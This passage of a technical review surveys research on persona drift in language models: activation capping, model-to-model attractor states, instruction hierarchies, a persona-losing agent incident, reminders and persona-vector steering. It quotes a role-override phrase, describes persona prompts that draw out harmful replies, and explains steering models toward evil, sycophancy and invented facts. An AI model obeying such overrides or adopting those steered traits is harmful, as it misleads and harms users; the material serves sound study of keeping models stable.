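The researchers tried several floors and chose one close to the default Assistant's average projection. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80). Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to draw out such responses. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

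When the researchers replayed the user messages from the troubling conversations, the capped models behaved better. Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and didn't reinforce the user's delusions. Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contacting other people.

The 60% reduction may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the floor and the layers partly by how well they performed on the same kinds of tests. Without capping, the harmful prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% reduction roughly a quarter to a third would still work. All the models were open-weight, and none was among the most capable, even at the time. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. The users in the long conversations were almost all simulated, and real people in distress may write differently. Like other activation steering, the method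 needs access to the model's internals.

### Two directions of drift

"Persona drift" therefore covers two problems that call for different remedies. The first is that a general assistant can move away from the Assistant character, as Qwen did with the user who thought the model was conscious. The second is that an assigned persona can move back towards that character, as Lestat did after 100 rounds of recipes and travel plans.

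Lu and colleagues describe a case of the second kind of movement on the same axis. Qwen started in the role of a dishonest character and gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several practical explanations, and the projection rose back into the Assistant's normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns, though it had consistently complied with earlier ones. Practical questions seem to move the model toward the Assistant whatever persona it started with. This would explain why they keep a default model stable and why the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded faster when users wanted help with tasks.

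For a general assistant, the remedy is to hold the model near its default. Capping does this, and a well-timed change to a practical subject might too. The same treatment could make drift worse for an assigned persona, because a floor at the Assistant's usual position would probably pull a pirate or a vampire out of character sooner. It would do little for the editor, because the axis barely measures bluntness. An assigned persona needs something that renews it, such as a reminder of the prompt. The next section covers reminders, along with the abrupt reversion that *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies in agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt.

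A developer who sees drift in a transcript should therefore first work out how the character has changed. If the editor starts praising everything, it may have reverted to behaving like the Assistant. If it tells a grieving writer that it alone understands them, it is no longer behaving like either the editor or the Assistant, and reminding it to be blunt is the wrong response.

### When models talk to each other

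When two language models talk to each other, no person is there to change the subject or end the conversation. Each model responds to the other's last message, so a small habit they share can grow with every turn. In 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, tended to thank each other profusely and then drift into abstract spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points.

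In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same state in seven models from six companies. Each model held five open-ended conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual phase within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. So the state isn't limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of Anthropic's models reach it consistently.

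Models can also settle into more ordinary states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They turned every reply into an embedding and adjusted for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The regions stayed distinct when the copies discussed the question without assigned sides.

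When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Some models shifted more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would have with its own copy) to 1 (it ends where its partner would have with its own copy), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, and other models passed on a habit of flattery.

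Assigned positions were also unstable. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, while Grok held firmly to a supportive position. Developers of products in which several models talk to one another should test a persona with the models it will talk to, since Ko and Geiping found that the pull depended strongly on which models were paired.

Neither study of these dialogues measured positions on the Assistant Axis, so it's unclear whether spiritual bliss corresponds to the far end of that axis, where Llama and Gemma also turned mystical. The safety results don't suggest that bliss is dangerous. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues put harmful scientific requests after the finished dialogues, every model with room to improve gave more safe answers than without a dialogue. The gain was larger after dialogues that had reached bliss, but those came mostly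 from different models than the dialogues that hadn't. A dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. The improvement may come more from having a long, calm conversation than from its spiritual content.

These partner effects may also account for some of the drift in the experiment by Li and colleagues, rather than the length of the conversation, because its eight rounds took place between two copies of one model, each with its own instructions. *Persistent Personas?* makes this criticism of earlier studies and used a prepared list of user messages instead, but its personas still faded.

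## Keeping the persona prompt in force

The personas in the previous section faded while their prompts were still in place. A persona can also disappear if a user persuades the model to drop it, or if the software stops sending the prompt and no one notices.

### Why the system prompt outranks the user

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that many attacks on chat models worked because the models gave a developer's system prompt about as much weight as text from a user or a web page. Their remedy was to train the model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then text returned by tools such as web search.

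The ranking only matters when instructions conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the system prompt makes the model a car salesman bot. If a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply, because the request is compatible with that role. If a user writes "You are now a gardening helper!", the instruction conflicts with the system prompt, so the bot should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

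Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed them at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The model became much better at resisting attacks, including kinds its training hadn't covered, but it also refused some harmless requests.

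Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a formula that also covers the developer part described earlier. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that rank i allows. Working down from the highest rank:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer's prompt for the blunt editor requires every reply to name the worst fault first. The model can agree to a user's request for Spanish, because a reply in Spanish can still do this. It should ignore a request for nothing but praise, because no reply could both follow the prompt and contain only praise. "Please be gentler" is harder to judge, because whether a gentle reply can still be blunt depends on what the developer meant by "blunt". The developer can avoid this problem by stating in the prompt which parts of the editor's manner users may change.

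### How well the ranking holds

In early 2025, models often failed to follow the system prompt when a user contradicted it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) tested six models on simple conflicts, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted them. In a conflict, they followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

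Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system prompt against the user 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. Restrictions on topic and stance, which are closer to a persona than sentence counts are, held 93.8% of the time. The two studies used different conflicts, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of progress, but it is large enough to matter.

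The wording of a rule also matters. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when McCauley and colleagues strengthened it, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, IHEval, in which telling the model which instructions take priority helped little. The models in that benchmark were older, and a general statement about priority may also be less useful than a firm version of the specific rule. For the editor, "Keep this standard even if the writer asks you to drop it" is probably a better addition than "System instructions take priority".

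Some models don't treat the system prompt as an authority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. As a control, they also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system position itself. That position raised compliance with the system prompt by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts over the whole test. It had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, probably because that model's chat format has no system part and puts the text into the user's message.

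All eight models followed the system prompt at least 94% of the time when the user didn't contradict it. This may explain why Hu and colleagues, whose study is described in the section on writing prompts, found that Llama 3.1 8B responded strongly to a persona. Such a model can follow a persona reliably until a user objects to it.

Further training helps a model keep to the ranking of instructions. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept generating new attempts to make it break the ranking. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On conflicts between developer and user, where conflicts over a persona prompt would usually fall, its score rose from 83% to 95%. But a measure of how much users like the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

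Most of these tests check one reply to one user message, and many of the rules concern formatting. They are good evidence about whether a model would keep its persona when directly ordered to drop it, but weaker evidence about whether it would do so through forty messages of coaxing.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

The ranking can't keep a persona in force if the persona's prompt never reaches the model. David Fraile Navarro's *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* reconstructs a February 2026 incident involving Paul, a personal agent that ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5. In reply to an ordinary greeting from its user, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord, the chat service it was then using. When the user pointed this out, it went back to talking normally.

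Paul's software regularly sent it a "heartbeat", an automated message asking it to check whether anything needed doing. If nothing did, the agent replied with a fixed code. Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that these exchanges had gradually worn the persona away was wrong. With the persona prompt in place, the agent passed all 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation.

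The fault was in the software, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. Every message after the first resumed the session. In a two-turn test, Fraile Navarro recorded what the software sent to the model. The system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The missing text contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the information about the chat channel, but the conversation history arrived intact.

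In the main experiment, sessions went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human greeted the agent. A session failed if the agent sent the human its heartbeat code, didn't recognise the channel, or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions with the persona prompt on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 with the prompt on the first turn only. Among those 40, all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so more heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate.

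But losing the prompt didn't always remove the persona. When the first turn without the prompt came right after a rich conversation between Paul and a human, the agent treated Paul as someone else in 0 of 20 sessions. When that turn came after a single heartbeat, it did so in 8 of 10. Heartbeats are automated and also reveal less about Paul, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered.

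Restoring the prompt in time for the greeting prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. It also did so in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro left out the line naming Discord, so the agent wasn't just copying the right channel from the prompt. In five other sessions, the agent had already begun to treat Paul as a third party, and it resumed the Paul persona each time the prompt was restored.

Arguing with the agent worked much less well. The correction that had seemed to fix the original incident restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. One agent concluded that the correction was part of a conversation between the user and Paul and didn't concern it.

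Even the apparent recoveries were mostly superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept their prompt. These counts use a revised scoring scheme because the original categories were ambiguous, but the original scheme gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

The software removed the heartbeat code from replies to humans and discarded any reply that was then empty. It would have discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies, so Paul's users might sometimes have received no reply. Three months after the incident, someone independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw, the agent software on which Paul's system was based. OpenClaw's developers then changed it to resend the persona on every turn by default.

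### Being described and being the one who says "I"

Fraile Navarro distinguishes between a *represented* identity and an *enacted* one. An identity is represented if the model's context contains information about it, and enacted if the model speaks as that character when it says "I". After the prompt disappeared, Paul was still represented because his earlier messages were in the history, but in most sessions the model spoke as Claude.

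An agent can name its underlying model without having lost its persona prompt. Agents that still had the prompt typically said they were Paul, running on Opus 4.5, while agents that had lost it might say they were Claude and that Paul was the bot's name. A test that only searches for "Paul" would pass both answers.

The wording of the greeting also affected how visible the change was. When the human's greeting didn't use Paul's name, none of ten agents without the prompt treated Paul as someone else, and the conversation looked normal. But all ten said they were Claude when asked directly who they were, so the name in the original greeting had exposed the change rather than caused it.

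The blunt editor could fail unnoticed in the same way. If its prompt disappeared, its earlier harsh reviews would still be in the history, and the model might copy their style for a while. But it would no longer have the instruction to hold its view unless the writer offers a better reason, so it might well give in at the first complaint.

The study covers one model and one harness (the software that runs the model as an agent). The text that remained in the system prompt came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the agent may have taken its new identity from that text rather than fallen back on the Assistant persona it learned in training. The experiments don't separate these two explanations. The heartbeats also came closer together than they would in an agent that runs for weeks.

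A related failure, called "echoing", occurs when two models talk to each other and one takes on the other's role. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied conversations between a client with a persona and a model giving advice. When the models received an ordinary transcript as their history, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. Luo and Laban then stored each message under its speaker's name and, before each reply, labelled every message in the history as either the next speaker's own or its partner's. The raters then found no echoing. The change also reduced persona drift, though by less and not on every measure. The models were small or fairly old, but the fix takes almost no extra work and is worth trying in products where models talk to each other.

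### Do reminders work?

Resending the prompt prevents failures like Paul's, but it doesn't stop gradual drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues tested reminders as a remedy in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day, for a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every fourth turn, four models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. A falling score meant the student was losing the symptoms described in the persona prompt.

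The researchers inserted either the complete persona or a two-sentence reminder to keep to it. They did this at three fixed points in some conversations, and in others whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the starting ratings and wrote a specific correction. Each insertion was visible to the model for only one reply.

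| Inserted text | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

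Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift to appear before sending a reminder worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, and it took no fewer reminders because the score crossed the threshold so often. Repeating the complete persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. The short reminder had no clear effect on the moderate version of the student, so a subtle character may need the full text.

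The 87% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only the period after the first insertions could take effect, when much of the decline had already happened. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections and by 19.9 with none, a reduction of about 61%. The model writing the corrections also saw the scores on the questionnaire items used to measure success, so it could tailor its corrections to those items. A fairer trial would correct one set of behaviours and measure another. Still, telling a model exactly what it has stopped doing is sensible, and it had the largest effect for both versions of the student.

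The fixed reminders helped only briefly. Scores held roughly steady over stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one. Using five reminders instead of three seemed to help slightly, but the researchers ran those conversations separately and compared them only informally.

Ding and colleagues got a longer-lasting result when they tried to return coding agents to the *default* Assistant manner. They inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected style of answer. This restored the Assistant's manner in nearly all the models they measured, and they detected no fading over the period they tested. But their placebo exchanges suggest that almost any interruption may have a similar effect. An interruption that returns a model to its default could easily pull it out of an assigned persona.

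### Resisting social pressure

Users can also push a model out of character without giving it a conflicting order, for example by pleading or claiming expertise. The PERSIST benchmark tests responses to this kind of pressure, but on the related problem of whether an assistant continues to respect the *user's* stated preferences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these preferences the "persona" in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*.

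Each of the 1,200 test dialogues has about 13 turns. The first three or so make the user's preferences clear, and the next four contain vague or passing remarks that might seem to change them. The last six apply one main kind of pressure: an appeal to authority, emotion, urgency, what everyone else does, a favour owed or the relationship.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CORE, preserved the original preference under pressure 80.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the strongest existing method they tested. CORE trains a model to decide whether to change the stored preference after each new remark, wait for clarification, or give the remark no lasting effect. The model still accepts a real change of mind when the user states one clearly. Zhang and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and their main experiments used a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may differ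 in other settings.

Simple reminders raised the small model's alignment score from 22.0 to 37.7 in one of two companion tests, but only from 42.0 to 42.9 in the other.

None of this measures whether a model keeps its own character, but a tester could easily adapt the design. They could let the editor establish its standards on a few drafts, make some ambiguous remarks about preferring encouragement, and then try the six kinds of pressure in turn. The editor's instruction to reconsider only for a new fact or a better reason already requires the judgement that CORE trains. It is unclear whether a prompt alone can reliably produce that judgement.

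### A maintenance procedure

**Developers should send the whole persona prompt with every request.** Those who build each request by hand probably do this already. Some or all of the prompt is more likely to be left out when agent software manages the sessions, because the developer may never see what the software sends.

**Developers should inspect the outgoing request after a resume or a summary.** The chat window would not have revealed Paul's missing text. A developer can record the request, as Fraile Navarro did, and set up an alert for missing or changed persona text. The same check should follow any automatic summary of the conversation. The persona has to be in the system or developer part in its original wording, because a summary saying that "the assistant has been acting as an editor" would only describe the character. If the text is missing, the developer should restore it before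 trying to persuade the model to return to character.

**Reminders are worth adding only if long test conversations show drift.** They should at first repeat the complete persona on a fixed schedule, since the trial gives no reason to use a monitor that only decides when to intervene. A monitor is more useful for writing specific corrections, such as "Your last two reviews opened with praise. Name the worst fault first." Leins and colleagues sent their reminders as user messages labelled as system messages. In a public product, real system or developer messages are safer, because attackers also write fake system messages and a model shouldn't learn to trust them.

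**"Who am I talking to right now?" is a better question than "Are you still the editor?", which invites a yes.** Asking it in a copy of the conversation that is later discarded, as Ding and colleagues did with their test questions, keeps it from affecting the real session. The editor may name the underlying model, as long as it still speaks as the editor. The user can then give the same copy a weak first page, as in the earlier tests.

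## Changing character through the model's activations

A developer who runs the model on their own hardware can make the editor blunter without prompting it, by adding a persona vector to the activations at every token. The vector takes up no space in the conversation and can't be reworded when the conversation is summarized. But developers make these vectors from the behaviour of a prompted model, and prompting still works better for some things.

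### Making a persona vector

The usual method for making a persona vector comes from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and describes its steps in detail. It starts with a trait and a short description of it. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes a marking scheme and 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, half for making the vector and half for testing it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.

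For each reply, software records the activations at one layer and averages them over the reply's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose the trait is bluntness and the model answers two questions.

| | Blunt prompt | Gentle prompt | Difference |
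|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a poem | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Question about a report | (7, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Average | (6, 3) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |

The question about a report raises both numbers by 2 under either prompt, so subtracting removes the effect of the question's subject and leaves the effect of the prompt, v = (4, 1).

To steer the model, the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv. If h is (2, 3) and α is 0.5, the new activation is (4, 3.5). With α = −0.5 it is (0, 2.5), which should make the model gentler. Anthropic reports that, as expected, adding the vector for evil made the model talk about unethical acts, adding the one for sycophancy made it flatter the user, and adding the one for hallucination made it invent information.

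A persona vector can carry only what its prompts brought out, which may include traits the developer didn't want. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy" as one of the prompts for its "impolite" vector. A developer who used that vector for the editor would probably get rudeness along with the bluntness. It would be safer to make a new vector from prompts that ask for bluntness about the text and courtesy to the writer.

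### Steering as a changed bias

Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as a small edit to the model's weights. Parts of each layer multiply an input x by a grid of weights W and then add a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. If the developer adds αv to the result:

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side describes an unsteered layer whose bias is b + αv. In the example, if Wx is (1, 2) and b is (1, 1), the activation is (2, 3). Adding αv = (2, 0.5) gives (4, 3.5), and so does changing the bias to (3, 1.5). The developer could therefore save the steered editor as an ordinary model with one changed bias, and its replies would have exactly the same probabilities.

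The equality holds only if the vector and its strength are the same at every token, including the tokens of the prompt. Activation capping, for example, doesn't meet this condition because it adds nothing until the model drifts. The bias must also feed directly into the activations the developer wants to steer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that training a bias deeper inside a layer is different, because the layer transforms the bias before it reaches those activations.

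Even a small change to a model's activations can have a large effect. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four small models and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train one added vector per layer. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths rose from 66% to 87%, the same as when they trained all its weights. The base version rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% after full training, though much of this gain probably came from learning to give answers in the required format. The study also tested maths rather than character, and its vectors were trained rather than calculated by averaging activations from prompted replies. Still, the result suggests that fixed vectors can produce much of the improvement from fine-tuning when the model already has the ability.

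A fixed vector also changes the activations in the same way whatever the model is writing, which is why Bigelow and colleagues could treat steering as a shift in a persona's starting odds. A model steered to be a blunt editor is as blunt in a condolence letter as in a review, unless the software switches the vector off.

### Detecting and preventing a change of character

A persona vector can measure a trait as well as change it. The measure is the projection of the activation h onto the vector v, which is h·v divided by the length of v. In the example, the average blunt reply has a projection of 6.5 and the average gentle one 2.4. A new activation of (5, 2) has a projection of 5.3, which is closer to the blunt average, so the model is probably being blunt.

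Chen and colleagues tested this with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection, measured before the model started its reply, predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. A developer could use the same measurement to catch the editor turning sycophantic before the writer sees the reply. But the test prompts explicitly encouraged or discouraged the trait, so the results are weaker evidence that the method would detect an editor softening gradually over forty messages.

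Fine-tuning can also change a model's character by accident. One of the study's datasets contained maths questions with wrong answers, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. Chen and colleagues found that such changes correlated strongly with shifts in the models' activations along the matching persona vectors.

They could also predict the changes from the data before any training. For each example, they compared the projection of the reply in the dataset with that of the reply the model would have written. A large difference means the example would pull the model towards the trait. They tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the largest differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and models trained on the examples with the smallest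 differences usually showed less.

The method still worked after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples would have looked harmless to a person checking the data. For instance, requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

If training has already changed the model for the worse, a developer can subtract the unwanted vector whenever the model runs. In the study, this reversed the changes but lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore tried adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, but the bias formula explains it more directly. Suppose that fitting some flawed data requires a push of 2 along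 the evil direction. Training would normally adjust the weights to produce that push. If the developer supplies it by adding αv, training needs to change the weights very little, and the push disappears when the developer removes αv.

Preventative steering kept the models well behaved with little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary check, the researchers also trained a model on *correct* medical answers while adding the evil vector. The model scored 72.4 on MMLU before training, 72.3 after training with the vector, and 68.8 after the same training without it. Training reduced its medical mistakes from 12% to 4% in both cases. The results are encouraging, but the main experiments used only two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and focused on three bad traits.

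### Dispositions and knowledge

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts on 50 behaviours. This study appears in the first section under its later title, *What Can We Actually Steer?*, with a warning about its use of GPT-4 as a baseline. Bas and Novak also gave the prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, the model they steered, which is a fairer comparison. However, one caption gives Llama 2 70B as the prompted model, so there is some doubt about whether the two models were the same. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

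| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than prompting on the first two types and much worse on the other two. Over all the trials, steered responses scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted responses. Steered models often acted out the trait instead of answering the question.

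Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but doesn't supply knowledge. A neurotic character answers any question in a neurotic way, so adding one direction to the activations may be enough to produce it. Playing Marie Curie requires particular facts, such as the discovery of radium, and adding a "Marie Curie vector" doesn't bring them out.

The model had those facts, since it scored 89.1 when prompted. One possible explanation is the averaging. If one reply mentions radium and another mentions Warsaw, the average keeps mostly what the replies share, which is their manner. With a prompt, the name "Marie Curie" stays in the text, so at each token the model can draw on whatever it associates with the name.

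Other results in the paper fit the conclusion less well. Steering did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters, which requires no knowledge of any person. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, above personality traits, which is hard to reconcile with the table. They also steered only at layer 15, and some behaviours may respond better at other layers. The safest conclusion is that a single averaged vector is a poor way to make a model imitate a specific person.

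### Too much of a vector

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

The two-number example suggests why. With α = 20, steering adds (80, 20), which moves (2, 3) to (82, 23) and (3, 1) to (83, 21). The gap between the two activations is the same as before, but it is now tiny relative to their size, and layers usually rescale their inputs, so little of the gap remains. If later layers used it to identify which question the model was answering, they have nearly lost that information. An incoherent reply can't show much bluntness, so the trait score eventually falls too.

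A good steering strength is hard to choose without testing. Bas and Novak found that vectors did not work better when the two sets of replies they came from differed more sharply (r = −0.05). Using more examples did help, at least for a vegan persona, where it allowed stronger steering before output quality collapsed.

Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards six traits. For five of them, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the model's writing incoherent. MMLU only requires the model to pick a letter, so it doesn't test writing. A developer who steers the editor should read its reviews as well as check its benchmark scores. A good MMLU score after preventative steering is also weak evidence about the quality of the writing.

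Wu and Henriksson had three models answer school exam questions while steered with seven trait vectors and their opposites, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The humour vector lowered Qwen3 4B's score by 0.42. All seven opposite vectors, including "serious" and "factual", also lowered its scores, so steering seems to have disturbed the model regardless of direction. Some steered answers contained made-up evidence or contradicted themselves. Steering harmed essays and literary analysis much more than answers to science questions.

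The larger Qwen3 32B showed no significant loss. That may mean larger models tolerate steering better, but Wu and Henriksson used α = 2 for every model, and the same value can steer one model more strongly than another.

They also steered the models while they were marking. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness marked more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism marked more leniently. The shifts were at most 0.03 in the Qwen models, but gpt-oss-20b raised its marks by 0.23 when steered away from evil. A model working as an editor judges texts, so a vector meant to change its tone could also change its judgments.

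### Copying a prompt token by token

Trait scores alone make plain steering look better than it is, because they don't measure the coherence it loses. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting reached. To find out why prompts work better, they ran replies written under a persona prompt through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted the activations at each token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas plain steering applies the same change at every token.

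Their method learns the size of the push from the activation itself:

h ← h + α·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

Training sets the vector v, the list of numbers w and the number c so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible. When w·h + c is negative, λ is zero and the method does not steer that token. The best version applies the method at every layer. The table gives average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

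| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, the ordinary persona vector scores far below the prompt. The new method scores slightly above the prompt on the Llama models and clearly above it on Qwen. But a fixed vector does almost as well if developers train it to imitate the prompt and apply it at every layer (second row), so varying the strength isn't the main reason the new method does well. Varying the strength mattered more when Heyman and Vandeputte steered at only one layer, where it raised the score on Llama 3.1 8B from 50.1 to 74.7.

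*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) splits the effect of in-context examples into a constant part, which acts like a fixed steering vector, and other parts that depend on the input and refine the constant part.

Steering's advantage over prompting was less consistent on formatting instructions, such as how many sections to write. Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of them with the best steering method and 86% with a prompt. Combining a prompt with steering raised this to 93%, with almost no loss of coherence. The combination also beat the prompt alone on three other models, though their output usually became less coherent. For the editor, this suggests keeping rules such as "name the worst fault first" in the prompt and using a vector to reinforce the editor's manner.

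Prompts come only at the start, while most steering continues through the whole reply. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried steering only briefly, beginning at the last token of the prompt. They proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a word to the prompt. The proof covers a single head with the rest of the context held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model.

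Steering a few tokens, or even one, often kept much of the effect of full steering and did less harm to the model's other abilities. Across four models and five tasks, it balanced control and ability about as well as prompting, and sometimes better. Brief steering can have a lasting effect because the first steered words stay in the text and influence what follows, much as the editor's early replies do. The effect could still fade over a long conversation, even if it lasts through one reply.

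### Setting the dose

A steering strength of 2 can produce mild agreement in one model and grovelling in another. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the developer request a trait score instead, such as 60 out of 100 for sycophancy. They train a small add-on network that takes a description of a trait and steers the model towards that trait. Then they run the model on ten questions at a range of strengths, fit a rising curve to the average scores, and use it to find the strength that should give the requested score.

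With sycophancy targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80, Qwen3 8B averaged 13, 37, 56 and 81 on ten new questions. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points. This includes only the targets within the range of the curves, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Individual replies can be well above or below the average, so one writer may get a much harsher review than another.

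The add-on also produced stronger traits than ordinary persona vectors while keeping coherence at 75 or above. On Llama, its trait scores averaged 75, against 42 for the ordinary vectors. But the ordinary vector scored higher on hallucination in both Qwen and Gemma. Jin and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of steering, not with prompts. The graded adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues put in their prompts would be much easier to try.

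A developer who changes the add-on also has to measure the calibration curve again. After further training of the add-on for Qwen, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

### Combining traits

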